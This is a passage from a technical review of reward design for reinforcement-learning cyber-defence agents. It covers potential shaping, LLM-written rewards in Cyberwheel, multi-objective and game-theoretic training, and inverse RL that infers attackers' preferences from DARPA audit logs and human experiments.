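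Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, so that every optimal move earned zero and every other move earned less. A Q-learner soon found good routes when its estimates started at zero, but had not settled on one after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. With estimates starting at 1, every move turns out worse than the agent expects, so it has to try them all repeatedly, while at −1 even poor moves turn out better than it expects, so it repeats them.

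Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential, chosen so that a step without progress barely changes the starting estimates. They also tested such shifts with deep Q-networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley and loses a point per step, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. The shift of 1, which cancels the lost point, worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns a point per step, every positive shift they tried ruined training.

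Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran a more demanding test with PPO in November 2026. Their agent had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of lava, and could see only nearby cells. They fixed their main comparisons in advance and trained ten agents per condition. One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other measured the length of the shortest walkable path. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, which is higher for agents that learn sooner.

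| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 cells | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 × 5 cells | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Unshaped agents often failed to find the gap that the shortest path goes through. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, and the straight line often leads into the lava. A potential that counts compromised machines might cause the same problem for a network defender if the best defence sometimes gives up a few machines to protect an important route.

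Shaping also led the agent into lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The potential was negative until the end of an episode, when it had to be zero, so stepping into lava brought an immediate bonus. The bonus only returns what the agent lost earlier and can't make lava optimal, but an inexperienced agent responds to it. A cyber gym that ends an incident when the network falls would have the same problem if its potential were minus the number of compromised machines.

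On an easier map with a wall instead of lava, all ten unshaped agents with the smaller view learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did and went round in loops instead. When the potential was shifted so that standing still lost points instead of earning them, two of ten agents failed, and the researchers don't know why.

### Small margins and ties

Rewards with the same optimum can differ in how easily an agent can tell which action is best. In the one-machine network, waiting on a clean machine is better than restoring it by the restore penalty, but the result varies by much more than that depending on whether the attacker gets in at that step. Suppose the agent already knows the value of each state and compares the average results of the two actions. It needs about seven trials of each action for the gap to be twice its standard error when the penalty is 0.5,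 and nearly 8,000 when the penalty is 0.01. When the penalty is near its upper limit of 1.64, the agent has the same difficulty deciding whether to restore a compromised machine.

When restoring a machine carries no penalty, waiting and restoring are equally good, and which one the agent learns depends on the details of training. The sparse positive agents probably restored the entry machine at every step because a neural network can learn to do this by making one action more probable in every state, without learning to use the alerts. Rescaling the reward, adding a constant or adding a potential can't break the tie, because these changes preserve it exactly. To break it, the designer has to add a penalty for restoring that is large enough to affect what the agent learns.

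### Shaping with incomplete alerts

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies even when alerts are incomplete, whether the potential depends on the network's true state, the alerts or the defender's beliefs. Bates and colleagues leave open how to find a potential that helps, and each of these choices has its own difficulty.

A simulator can compute a potential from the true state, but the agent's rewards then depend on information it can't observe. Suppose the one-machine defender gets no alerts and waits on a machine that was clean a moment ago. With Φ(Clean) = 1, shaping adds −0.1 if the machine stays clean and −1 if the attacker gets in, but the defender's observations are the same in both cases. The critic has to predict V − Φ without knowing Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest this as a possible cause of their looping agents but did not test it. They found no clear evidence that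 a smaller view changed the benefit of shaping, though their estimates were imprecise.

A potential based on alerts avoids this problem but can discourage the agent from looking for intruders. If the potential is minus the number of machines with alerts, the agent receives an immediate penalty when its analysis uncovers a hidden intruder but none when the intruder stays hidden. The penalty cancels out later, but early in training the agent may learn to stop analysing machines.

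The third option is a potential that depends on the defender's belief, which is the probability of each network state given everything observed so far. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) introduced this for agents that plan only a few steps ahead. In the example, a potential equal to the probability that the machine is clean adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55 every time the defender waits, which is the average of −0.1 and −1. This removes the noise, but computing the belief requires knowing how often attacks succeed. For 50 machines, the belief covers 2⁵⁰ patterns of clean and compromised machines unless the designer simplifies it. The designer still has to guess a good potential, as *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) notes for a different search problem.

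Yawning Titan would be an easy place to start because, in the experiments by Bates and colleagues, the agent saw which machines were compromised at the end of each step. A potential based on the number of compromised machines would therefore have needed no hidden information.

### What a designer can gain

A designer can choose among equivalent rewards to make training faster and more reliable. In the setting where subtracting 1 helped, it raised the share of optimal runs from 40% to 80%. If she trains three agents and keeps the one with the best ground truth score, the same change raises her chance of getting an optimal defender from 78% to 99%.

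She should use only changes that remain safe when the attacker changes: rescaling, potential shaping with zero potential at the end of each incident, and adding a constant if all incidents have the same length. This rules out S'-redistribution. No experiment has yet shown which constant or potential will work best for a given network and algorithm, so she has to try several, with many runs of each. She can choose among them by results alone because they all express the same goal. Choosing a restore penalty this way would be a mistake, since a different penalty changes what she is asking the agent to do.

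## Writing a reward for a stated attacker

Some researchers fit the reward to a particular network and attacker instead of using the simulator's default reward. This may help the agent learn the defence the designer already wanted, or it may make a different defence optimal.

### Rewards proposed by a language model

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the rewards for a 15-machine network in the Cyberwheel simulator. At each step the defender places a decoy, removes one or does nothing. The attacker follows a script that scans the network, moves between machines, gains higher privileges and finally causes an "impact", such as encrypting a machine or stealing data.

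The researchers gave the model a reward file written by experts and asked for a more "proactive" defender. The model's first version rewarded the defender for placing decoys, so they asked for a second that kept a penalty for placing them. Amounts marked "per step" apply at every step for the rest of the incident.

| Defender's reward | Place a decoy | Remove a decoy | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
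| Expert baseline | −20 | −1 | 0 |
| Proactive 1 | +20, then +2 per step | −10, then −2 per step | −5, then −1 per step |
| Proactive 2 | −5, then −0.5 per step | −10 | −5, then −1 per step |

These rewards express different goals. Placing a decoy and then removing it scores 21 points less than doing nothing twice under the baseline, but about 25 points more under the first proactive reward. Potential shaping can't account for this reversal, because both sequences leave the same decoys in place and shaping would add the same amount to each. Rescaling can't reverse their order either.

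The language model also rewrote the points for the attacker's actions. The defender loses these points when an attack hits a real machine and gains them when it hits a decoy. An impact is worth 50 points in the baseline, 150 in the "aggressive" version and 15 in the "stealthy" one, and the last two versions add 50 points for every later step. The attacker's script never changed, and Mukherjee and colleagues confirm that it behaved alike in all nine combinations, so they trained defenders on nine rewards against a single attacker.

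They scored each defender by the number of steps before the attacker's first impact. This measure doesn't depend on the points the reward assigns to impacts or decoys, but it also ignores what decoys cost. The table shows how many steps passed without an impact in 95% of the 50 test incidents.

| Points for the attacker's actions | Baseline defender | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
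| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The researchers suggest using the baseline defender against an ordinary attacker and switching to the second proactive defender against a stealthy or aggressive one. The experiment included no stealthy or aggressive attacker, so it can't support this advice. If the differences it found are real, the designer should use the combination that held out for 18 steps. They may not be, since each figure depends on the two or three worst incidents and the researchers report no repeated training runs.

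Rewarding decoys directly did not reliably delay the attacker. With the aggressive points, the first proactive defender used 39.5% of its actions on decoys and held out for 12 steps, while the second used 22.4% and held out for 15.

### Advice as a small bonus

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) kept the gym's reward and used a language model only to add small bonuses. They trained PPO agents in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, against B-line and Meander. Their software stores situations in which an attack has just spread to a new machine. After every ten batches of 2,048 steps, it sends up to 20 of the most recent of these to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with instructions tailored to the attacker. The model recommends an action for each affected machine, such as analysing or restoring it. In such situations, the agent gets an extra 0.01 points for choosing the recommended action and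 a smaller bonus for related actions. The finished agent works without the language model.

The bonus depends on the action, so it isn't potential shaping, and the researchers don't claim that it preserves the optimal policy. But the bonuses add up to at most 1 point over a 100-step incident, so a policy that is optimal with them falls at most 1 point short of the best total without them. In CAGE 2, 1 point is the penalty for a single restore. The researchers also normalise during training, and if they scaled the gym's rewards down before adding the bonus, the shortfall could exceed 1 point on the gym's original scale.

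The table gives the average total per incident after 300,000 training steps, without the bonus.

| Gym and attacker | Ordinary PPO | Best potential shaping | Ask the Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The advised agents' lead over ordinary PPO was often larger earlier in training. Against Meander in CAGE 2, they lost 98.8 points after 100,000 steps, while ordinary PPO lost 139.9. The final gap of 1.8 points in that setting is hard to judge because the researchers don't give the number of training runs.

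The claim is that agents learn the same goal faster, so the gym's own reward is a suitable measure, but it doesn't measure whether that goal describes a good defence. The comparison with potential shaping is also narrow, because Martinez and colleagues tried only one potential, a threat score based on what the defender can see, at three strengths. Such a potential can discourage an agent from looking for hidden intruders.

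### Keeping the objectives separate

In both of these methods, someone fixes the trade-off between security and disruption before training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead records a separate total for each objective. In the one-machine network with p = 0.5, starting from a clean machine, the discounted totals are:

| Policy | Compromised steps | Restores |
|---|---|---|
| Restore only when compromised | 3.10 | 3.10 |
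| Never restore | 8.18 | 0 |
| Restore at every step | 3.10 | 10 |

Restoring at every step is never the best choice, because the intended defence achieves the same security with fewer restores. The other two policies are on the Pareto front, meaning that neither can be improved on one objective without a loss on the other. An operator can compare them directly without choosing a restore penalty. Designers with c = 0.5 and c = 1 would both choose the intended defence, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about c for this network and attacker.

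*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) tests this against the Meander attacker on an enlarged CAGE 2 network with nine user machines and six enterprise servers. One objective was the standard reward. The other was the number of services that ordinary users could reach, which falls when the defender restores a machine.

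They began with a version of PPO that estimates each objective separately and combines the estimates with weights fixed before training. They trained one agent for each of 11 weightings, which took about four hours per agent. Agents with a weight of 0 to 0.2 on user access performed almost alike. Between 0.3 and 0.6, users gained considerably more access with little extra intrusion. Higher weights brought much more intrusion and little extra access, and at a weight of 1 the attacker disrupted the operational server. An operator could store these agents and switch between them. When the researchers switched from one agent to another halfway through a simulated incident, the results shifted towards the new priority.

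A weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. The (4, 4) policy may be the sensible compromise, but for any weights that add up to 1 it totals 4, while one of the others totals at least 5. Chebyshev weighting, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, can find the compromise policy. In this study, Chebyshev weighting slightly improved some results, but more of the agents clustered at the extremes.

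The researchers also trained a single neural network that takes the desired total for each objective as input, so that an operator could set the trade-off after training. Training took 48 hours, and the network then produced much the same results whatever targets they entered. They suspect the method can't distinguish a lucky incident from a well-defended one, which matters when both attackers and users behave randomly.

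Separating the objectives may also help when the goal stays the same. O'Driscoll and colleagues split the standard reward into two parts and weighted them equally, which only rescales the reward. In what they call a typical run, the agent learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO, and its final total reward was about 17% better.

Fixed weights are still in use. *CSLE* (2026), which describes a platform for automated security management, uses one weight, η, to balance service to users against the harm from intrusions. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) starts from an alert-sorting agent with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then trains policies for 21 weightings. It tests three versions of the agent that differ in what they observe. Two produced no policy that met the strictest limit, while the third did better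 than the existing models, so varying the weights was not enough without suitable observations.

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) let the operator set the trade-off after training without storing an agent for every weighting. They used a version of CAGE 2 with extra login, database and front-end servers, and left these servers out of the reward. A PPO agent trained on this reward defended the operational server and neglected the extra ones. The researchers then wrote a second policy that favours actions protecting the extra servers. At each step, the defender follows this policy with probability α and the trained agent otherwise. The operator can raise α during an incident, which openly changes the intended behaviour.

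The alignment score is the share of steps in which the defender takes an action that serves the chosen aim. It rises almost in proportion to α, but this is nearly true by construction. Damage to the extra servers is a more independent measure, and agents retrained with a bonus for protecting these servers often did best on it. They also kept more of the standard reward. However, their alignment score was about 0.91 in a network of 16 machines and collapsed in the largest networks, which had up to 61. With α = 1, the score stayed near 1 at every network size.

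How much a given α reduces the standard reward depends on the attacker. At high values of α, the standard reward fell steeply when the attacker targeted the extra servers, but much less when it targeted other machines. An operator who chooses α from results against one attacker may therefore want a different value against another.

### Attackers that respond

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that a designer can treat the attacker as part of an MDP only while the attacker's policy is fixed. If the attacker also learns, the problem is a stochastic game, in which each player has its own reward and its best policy depends on the other's.

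Exploitability measures how vulnerable a defender is to such an attacker. *AI vs. AI*, a poster by Miles from the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, defines it as the attacker's gain from switching from its current methods to the ones the defender finds hardest. Suppose the attacker in the one-machine network wants as many compromised steps as possible and has been holding back a faster exploit that would raise p from 0.5 to 0.9. Against the intended defence, using the exploit raises the discounted number of compromised steps from 3.10 to 4.48, so the exploitability is about 1.4.

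A defender who never restores the machine has an exploitability of only 0.7, because the attacker already holds the machine most of the time. Low exploitability under this definition therefore doesn't prove that a defence is good. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) avoid this problem in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* by defining exploitability as the largest gain either player could make by changing only its own policy. With c = 0.5, the defender who never restores could gain 3.5 points by adopting the intended defence, so this pair of policies scores 3.5, while the intended defence still scores 1.4.

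To reduce exploitability, researchers train both sides in a loop called policy-space response oracles, a generalisation of the older double-oracle method:

1. Start with a few attackers and a few defenders, and simulate every pair to estimate what each side earns.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table. This gives a probability for each attacker and each defender.
3. Train a new defender against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of defenders.
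4. Add both to the table and repeat until neither improves on the current mixtures.

The result is usually a set of defenders with a probability for each, not a single agent. *CyGym* (2025) and *PoolFlip* (2025) use versions of this loop for network defence. The number of pairs to simulate grows with the square of the number of policies, so Lanier and colleagues simulate mainly the pairs that could change the equilibrium and predict the outcomes of the rest.

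According to Miles, BAE Systems used a version of this approach that combines several training methods. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby et al., 2025) describes a method of this kind. On the poster, exploitability falls from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2, with an attacker trained by PPO, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, with an attacker trained by a genetic algorithm. The two gyms score in different units, so only the changes within each are meaningful.

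True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current methods and gain zero. The result of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the ones already in use. This is encouraging, since the same kind of search had earlier found a gain of 39.52, but a better search might still find a successful attack. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains why this is hard to rule out. The double-oracle method reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact, but computing exact best responses is intractable in large networks, so researchers use approximate ones.

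The loop also requires a reward for the attacker. As a shortcut, designers often give the attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed. In CAGE 2, an attacker trained this way would gain as much from provoking ten needless restores as from disrupting the operational server once. Some real attackers might have those preferences, but one who wants to steal data quietly would not. The defender's reward values, arbitrary or not, would also determine which attacks the defender learns to expect. A designer who wants a more realistic attacker needs separate evidence about real attackers' aims, for example from recorded attacks.

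### Potential shaping in games

Potential shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, so it remains safe when the attacker responds. If we hold either player's policy fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, where shaping doesn't change the best policies. Lu and colleagues allow each player to have its own potential, so a designer can shape the defender's reward and leave the attacker's alone, even if the two rewards no longer add up to zero.

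Exploitability doesn't change either, because if the potential is zero at the end of each incident, shaping lowers a player's total by the same amount under every policy. The total from Cyberwheel's decoy bonuses, however, depends on how many decoys the defender places. S'-redistribution isn't safe in a game, because the attacker may change its success rate.

These results concern exact equilibria, and shaping can still affect what the agents learn. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping may improve or worsen the performance of learning agents. Palmer and colleagues used shaping to speed up the computationally intensive search for best responses. If shaping helps the attacker learn, the measured exploitability of the same defender may rise, because the search finds attacks it previously missed.

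### Holding the reward fixed

A designer can test whether her reward suits more than one attacker. She trains several agents on it against the first attacker and tests them against other attackers, including one trained to beat them. She then trains new agents on the same reward against each of the other attackers. She scores all the agents with measures that the reward doesn't define, such as the ground truth score, the time to the first impact and the number of restores.

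If the old agents do badly against a new attacker and the retrained ones do well, the reward is probably adequate and the policy was too specialised. If the retrained agents also do badly, the cause could be the reward, the training or an attacker that no defence can stop. Training new agents on a different reward can help separate these explanations. If these agents do well, a good defence exists and the original reward failed to produce it.

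The experiments in Cyberwheel changed the reward and kept the attacker fixed, which is the reverse of this test. Martinez and colleagues varied the attacker but scored agents by the gym's reward. Mujtaba and colleagues came closer to this test by using attackers absent from training and counting damage separately. They found that when the attacker targeted other machines, agents trained with a strong bonus for protecting all the extra servers scored worse on the standard reward than unmodified agents.

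Retraining can reveal problems that testing only the old agents would miss. In the earlier example with c = 1.2, an agent trained at p = 0.5 keeps restoring the machine against the attacker with p = 0.9, resulting in 4.48 discounted compromised steps. An agent retrained on the same reward gives up the machine, and the figure rises to 8.90.

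## Inferring attackers' rewards from recorded attacks

*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) estimates attackers' rewards from the logs of six attacks. Here the attacker is the expert whose choices the inferred reward has to explain, and the defender is the observer.

### From audit logs to actions

An operating system's audit log records low-level events, such as a process writing to a file or receiving data from the internet. Shinde and Doshi turn it into a list of the attacker's actions in four steps:

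1. They build a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its arrows are time-stamped events that show which way information flowed.
2. From a known trace of the attack, such as a malicious file, they follow the arrows back to the point of entry, and then forward to everything the entry point affected.
3. They mark a process as untrusted if it received data from the attacker's connection or ran an untrusted file. The mark spreads to any file that an untrusted process writes and any process that it starts. This helps exclude harmless events.
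4. They search the graph for small templates, each of which represents an action from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, a privileged process that runs an untrusted file counts as privilege escalation.

The result is a sequence such as gaining user access, contacting the command server, downloading a tool and then escalating privileges. The MDP has eight actions. Its state records whether the attacker is active on the machine, has user or administrator privileges, has left evidence and has contacted a command server.

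The reward is a weighted sum of six features, each of which is 0 or 1 depending on the state and action:

| Feature | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | Downloading a tool |
| Attributability | Contacting a command server |
| Sophistication | Breaking in directly with administrator privileges |
| Impact | Escalating privileges |
| Evasion | Deleting evidence |
| Duration | Staying active, for example to steal data |

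### Six attacks and two methods

The logs come from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which red teams simulated advanced attackers to test logging software. Four attacks hit a FreeBSD machine (the CADETS data) and two hit a Linux machine (THEIA). Shinde and Doshi fitted the weights separately for each attack with two IRL methods. One is Bayesian and returns the most probable reward. The other chooses the weights that make the recorded actions most likely, without using the transition probabilities.

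The table gives the orderings from the Bayesian method, with features of similar weight grouped together. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two methods, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

| Attack | Actions | Inferred preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | {attributability, evasion, discoverability, impact, sophistication} > duration | 0.94 |
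| CADETS-2 | 7 | {attributability, discoverability} > {evasion, impact, duration, sophistication} | 0.82 |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | {attributability, impact, evasion, discoverability} > {sophistication, duration} | 0.94 |
| CADETS-4 | 17 | {attributability, discoverability, impact} > {evasion, duration} > sophistication | 0.77 |
| THEIA-1 | 12 | {attributability, discoverability, impact} > {evasion, duration, sophistication} | 0.94 |
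| THEIA-2 | 11 | {evasion, discoverability, attributability, impact} > {duration, sophistication} | 0.94 |

With six features, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring features. Only 6 of the 720 possible rankings come that close to a given one, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation of 0.77 for CADETS-4 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

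### What agreement between methods shows

Nobody knows the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi use the agreement between the two methods as a check. This agreement shows that the orderings depend little on the choice of algorithm, but it can't show that they match the attackers' true preferences. Both methods start from the same extracted actions, states and six features, and both assume that the attacker acts almost optimally, so a mistake in any of these affects both results in the same way. For instance, *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that a command to delete log files may be routine cleanup or the destruction of evidence. If the matching step mistakes cleanup for the destruction of evidence, both methods will overestimate the attacker's preference for evasion and still agree.

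Shinde and Doshi also report the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the inferred reward, between the recorded attack and attacks simulated from the learned policy. The average error is 1.2 to 4.4 for the Bayesian method and 1.5 to 11.8 for the other method. A low error means that the inferred reward leads to behaviour of about the same value as the recorded attack, but an all-zero reward would also have an error of 0.

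Their third check compares the orderings with a "ground truth" for each attack, which is a list of the features that stand out in its storyline. They took the storylines from log analysis and the exercise's reports, so the lists describe what the attackers did and are not independent evidence of what they wanted. A simple checklist that includes a feature if the attacker took the corresponding action at least once, with data theft counted as the action for duration, reproduces IRL's top group for all six attacks. IRL adds numerical weights and an order within each group, but no outside evidence shows whether these are right.

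### What the six features assume

An unrestricted reward over 16 states and eight actions has 128 values. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of six features reduces these to six weights. This removes most of the ambiguity, including nearly all potential shaping, because a shaping term is rarely a weighted sum of these features. But the assumption may be wrong, in which case the feasible set excludes the attacker's real reward.

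The high weight on attributability suggests that this has happened. The six attackers more likely contacted their command servers because they needed them to control the machine than because they all liked leaving clues to their identity, which is what the weight literally means. No feature represents control of the machine or completing the exercise, so the weight on attributability includes their benefit.

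The features also mix preference with ability. In CADETS-2, the weight for impact is negative, and Shinde and Doshi regard this as a correct inference from the attacker's failure to gain higher privileges. But suppose trying to gain higher privileges takes effort worth 1 point. One attacker values success at 10 points but expects only a 5% chance of it. Another values success at 0.5 points and is certain of it. Neither tries, because each expects to gain only 0.5 points. On a machine where both have a 50% chance, the first attacker would try and the second would not.

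Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, prove a general result of this kind for attackers who alter data to mislead a machine-learning model. They describe an attacker by its knowledge of the model, its capabilities and its objective. If the model is linear, then for any observed attack, a defender can fix any two of these arbitrarily and some choice of the third will make the attack optimal. The defender could therefore assume almost any objective and still find knowledge or capabilities that make the attack optimal.

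Their experiments also show that more data helps when the attacks differ from one another. Attacks on a linear model tend to look alike, so they reveal little about the attacker. With polynomial models, the best attack varies from one input to another, and the researchers recovered the attacker's objective almost perfectly on artificial data. However, their estimates of the attacker's knowledge barely improved between 100 and 5,000 observed attacks.

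### Experiments with human attackers

In an experiment, researchers can ask the attackers about themselves. The GAMBiT project, which US intelligence agencies funded, recruited 61 skilled participants to break into a simulated business network over two days. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that infers a participant's cognitive biases from network data. The software compares five models of the attacker, each with a utility function distorted by one bias, and updates the probability of each model after every action. This resembles IRL with only five candidate rewards. Because the researchers scale the five probabilities to sum to 1, the software always attributes some bias to the attacker, even if none of the five applies.

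The same attack log could support opposite conclusions about the same person, depending on how researchers translate a bias into actions. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, treat persistence techniques, which keep a way back into a machine, as signs of loss aversion because they protect access the attacker already has. The software that Beltz and colleagues describe treats them as risky actions that a loss-averse attacker would avoid, because they make discovery more likely. Yet the same project planted a note offering a quick but risky password shortcut and counted immediate use of it as loss aversion, on the grounds that the slower route feels like a loss of time.

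Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, applied a rival model to GAMBiT data to detect ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The model gave a probability above 0.5 in 15% of 1,583 observations, while the loss-aversion model never did. The two models gave their highest probabilities at different stages of the attack. Carney and colleagues conclude that a definitive test needs a defender who acts on the inferred bias and checks whether the attacker responds as predicted.

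GAMBiT's planted triggers are a step in that direction. Participants in the control group aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the true attack path, compared with 50% for a group whose network contained triggers. The triggers therefore diverted attackers, but a decoy can waste an attacker's time whether or not it exploits the intended bias.

Questionnaires offer a measure that doesn't come from the log. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) compared 33 participants' answers before attacking with the techniques they then used. More reflective participants moved between machines more often, relative to how much they scanned the network. But the counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumes, so the true uncertainty is nearly twice what the researchers report. With the usual correction, none of the 12 individual links they found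 remains significant, although two of the four questionnaires still predict the overall choice of techniques. In a smaller group studied by Hans and colleagues, more cautious attackers seemed to use more persistence techniques, but the overall regression was not significant.

The inferred preferences also depend on what the sensors record. In the attackers' own notes, Hans and colleagues found an average of 14 persistence techniques per person. In network logs from other rounds of the project, Kim and colleagues found persistence for only one of 33 participants. Applying IRL to the network logs alone would suggest that these attackers hardly cared about keeping access. In *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, Hans, Marsella and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources directly. The tactics their language model identified from network logs usually appeared in the notes too, but the model missed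 many tactics that leave few traces on the network.

### When reproducing behaviour is enough

Some uses don't require the attacker's true reward. Choi and colleagues built defences against their inferred attackers and compared them with defences built against the real ones. The defences built against inferred attackers generally achieved 90% to 100% of the improvement available from knowing the real attacker. In one test, the defence achieved at least 95% even though the estimate of the attacker's knowledge was no better than the starting guess. The comparison covers only cases where knowing the real attacker would have helped, and even there the possible improvement was small. It is also limited to the kinds of attack the defender had observed, and a new system might give the attacker new options.

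The largest application to real attackers concerns payment fraud. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear reward to fraudsters' payment records at Ant International, a payment company. The reward's features include reactions to feedback, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection. The researchers trained an artificial fraudster on this reward and added its payments to the training data for fraud detectors.

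In a 30-day live trial, training two detectors this way raised the share of all fraud found in the 2% of payments they rated riskiest by about three percentage points. The system detected 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses. In offline tests on the company's main detector, the IRL method increased the share of fraud caught by 1.6 percentage points, while copying the fraudsters' choices directly, without inferring a reward, slightly reduced it. The inferred reward was therefore useful, but the trial doesn't show that He and colleagues found what fraudsters want, because many different rewards could generate the realistic payments a detector needs.

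### Preferences as signatures

Shinde and Doshi suggest a more ambitious use for inferred rewards, which is to help identify a group after everything else about it has changed. Attackers constantly replace their tools, but their preferences may be more stable. Such a method could add to existing behavioural profiles because, according to *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), only a small fraction of known groups have distinctive behaviour, and the fraction shrinks as coverage grows from 152 groups to 800.

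The six DARPA attacks don't support the idea that preferences are distinctive. CADETS-2, CADETS-3 and CADETS-4 used two of the same command-server addresses, which suggests a common attacker, but their top groups of preferences all differ. CADETS-4 and THEIA-1 have the same top group but no address in common. This is only weak evidence against using preferences to identify an attacker, because the red teams may have shared servers. Across all six attacks, only impact, evasion and sophistication move in or out of the top group, so at most eight different top groups are possible. The exact weights could distinguish more attacker groups, but each set of weights comes from a single attack of 7 to 55 actions.

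*ARCANE* (2026) reports that sophisticated attackers adopt similar precautions, which makes them hard to tell apart, and suggests using the industries they target as additional evidence. One group may also imitate another. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), researchers had AI agents imitate five known groups, and the agents' actions matched the groups' official profiles with 55% to 80% precision. Since IRL computes the reward from the actions, it would infer the same preferences for a group and an impostor who copied its actions well enough.

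A convincing test would be to infer a group's weights from its attacks on one machine, then use them unchanged to predict what it does on another with different weaknesses and defences. Researchers would compare these predictions with ones based on other groups' weights and on a simple count of the group's past actions. If the group's own weights predicted best, that would be evidence of a stable preference. Shinde and Doshi propose, as future work, simulating an attacker with the inferred reward on other machines. The test would also require comparing those simulations with real attacks. As with transfer between networks, the inferred reward could pass this test without being the true one.

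Honeypots, which are decoy systems that record intruders, could supply the different machines. A defender could offer the same intruder one decoy where escalation is easy and another where it is hard, and learn whether an attacker who never escalates is unwilling or unable. In an earlier project, Shinde, Doshi and a colleague built a honeypot defender that used deception to find out which of several predefined aims an intruder had. *Honeyval* (2026) found that honeypots run by language models kept AI hacking agents engaged for about 2.6 times as many requests as rule-based honeypots did. *OntoLogX* (2025) uses a language model to label honeypot sessions with ATT&CK tactics, which could provide the action sequences for IRL.
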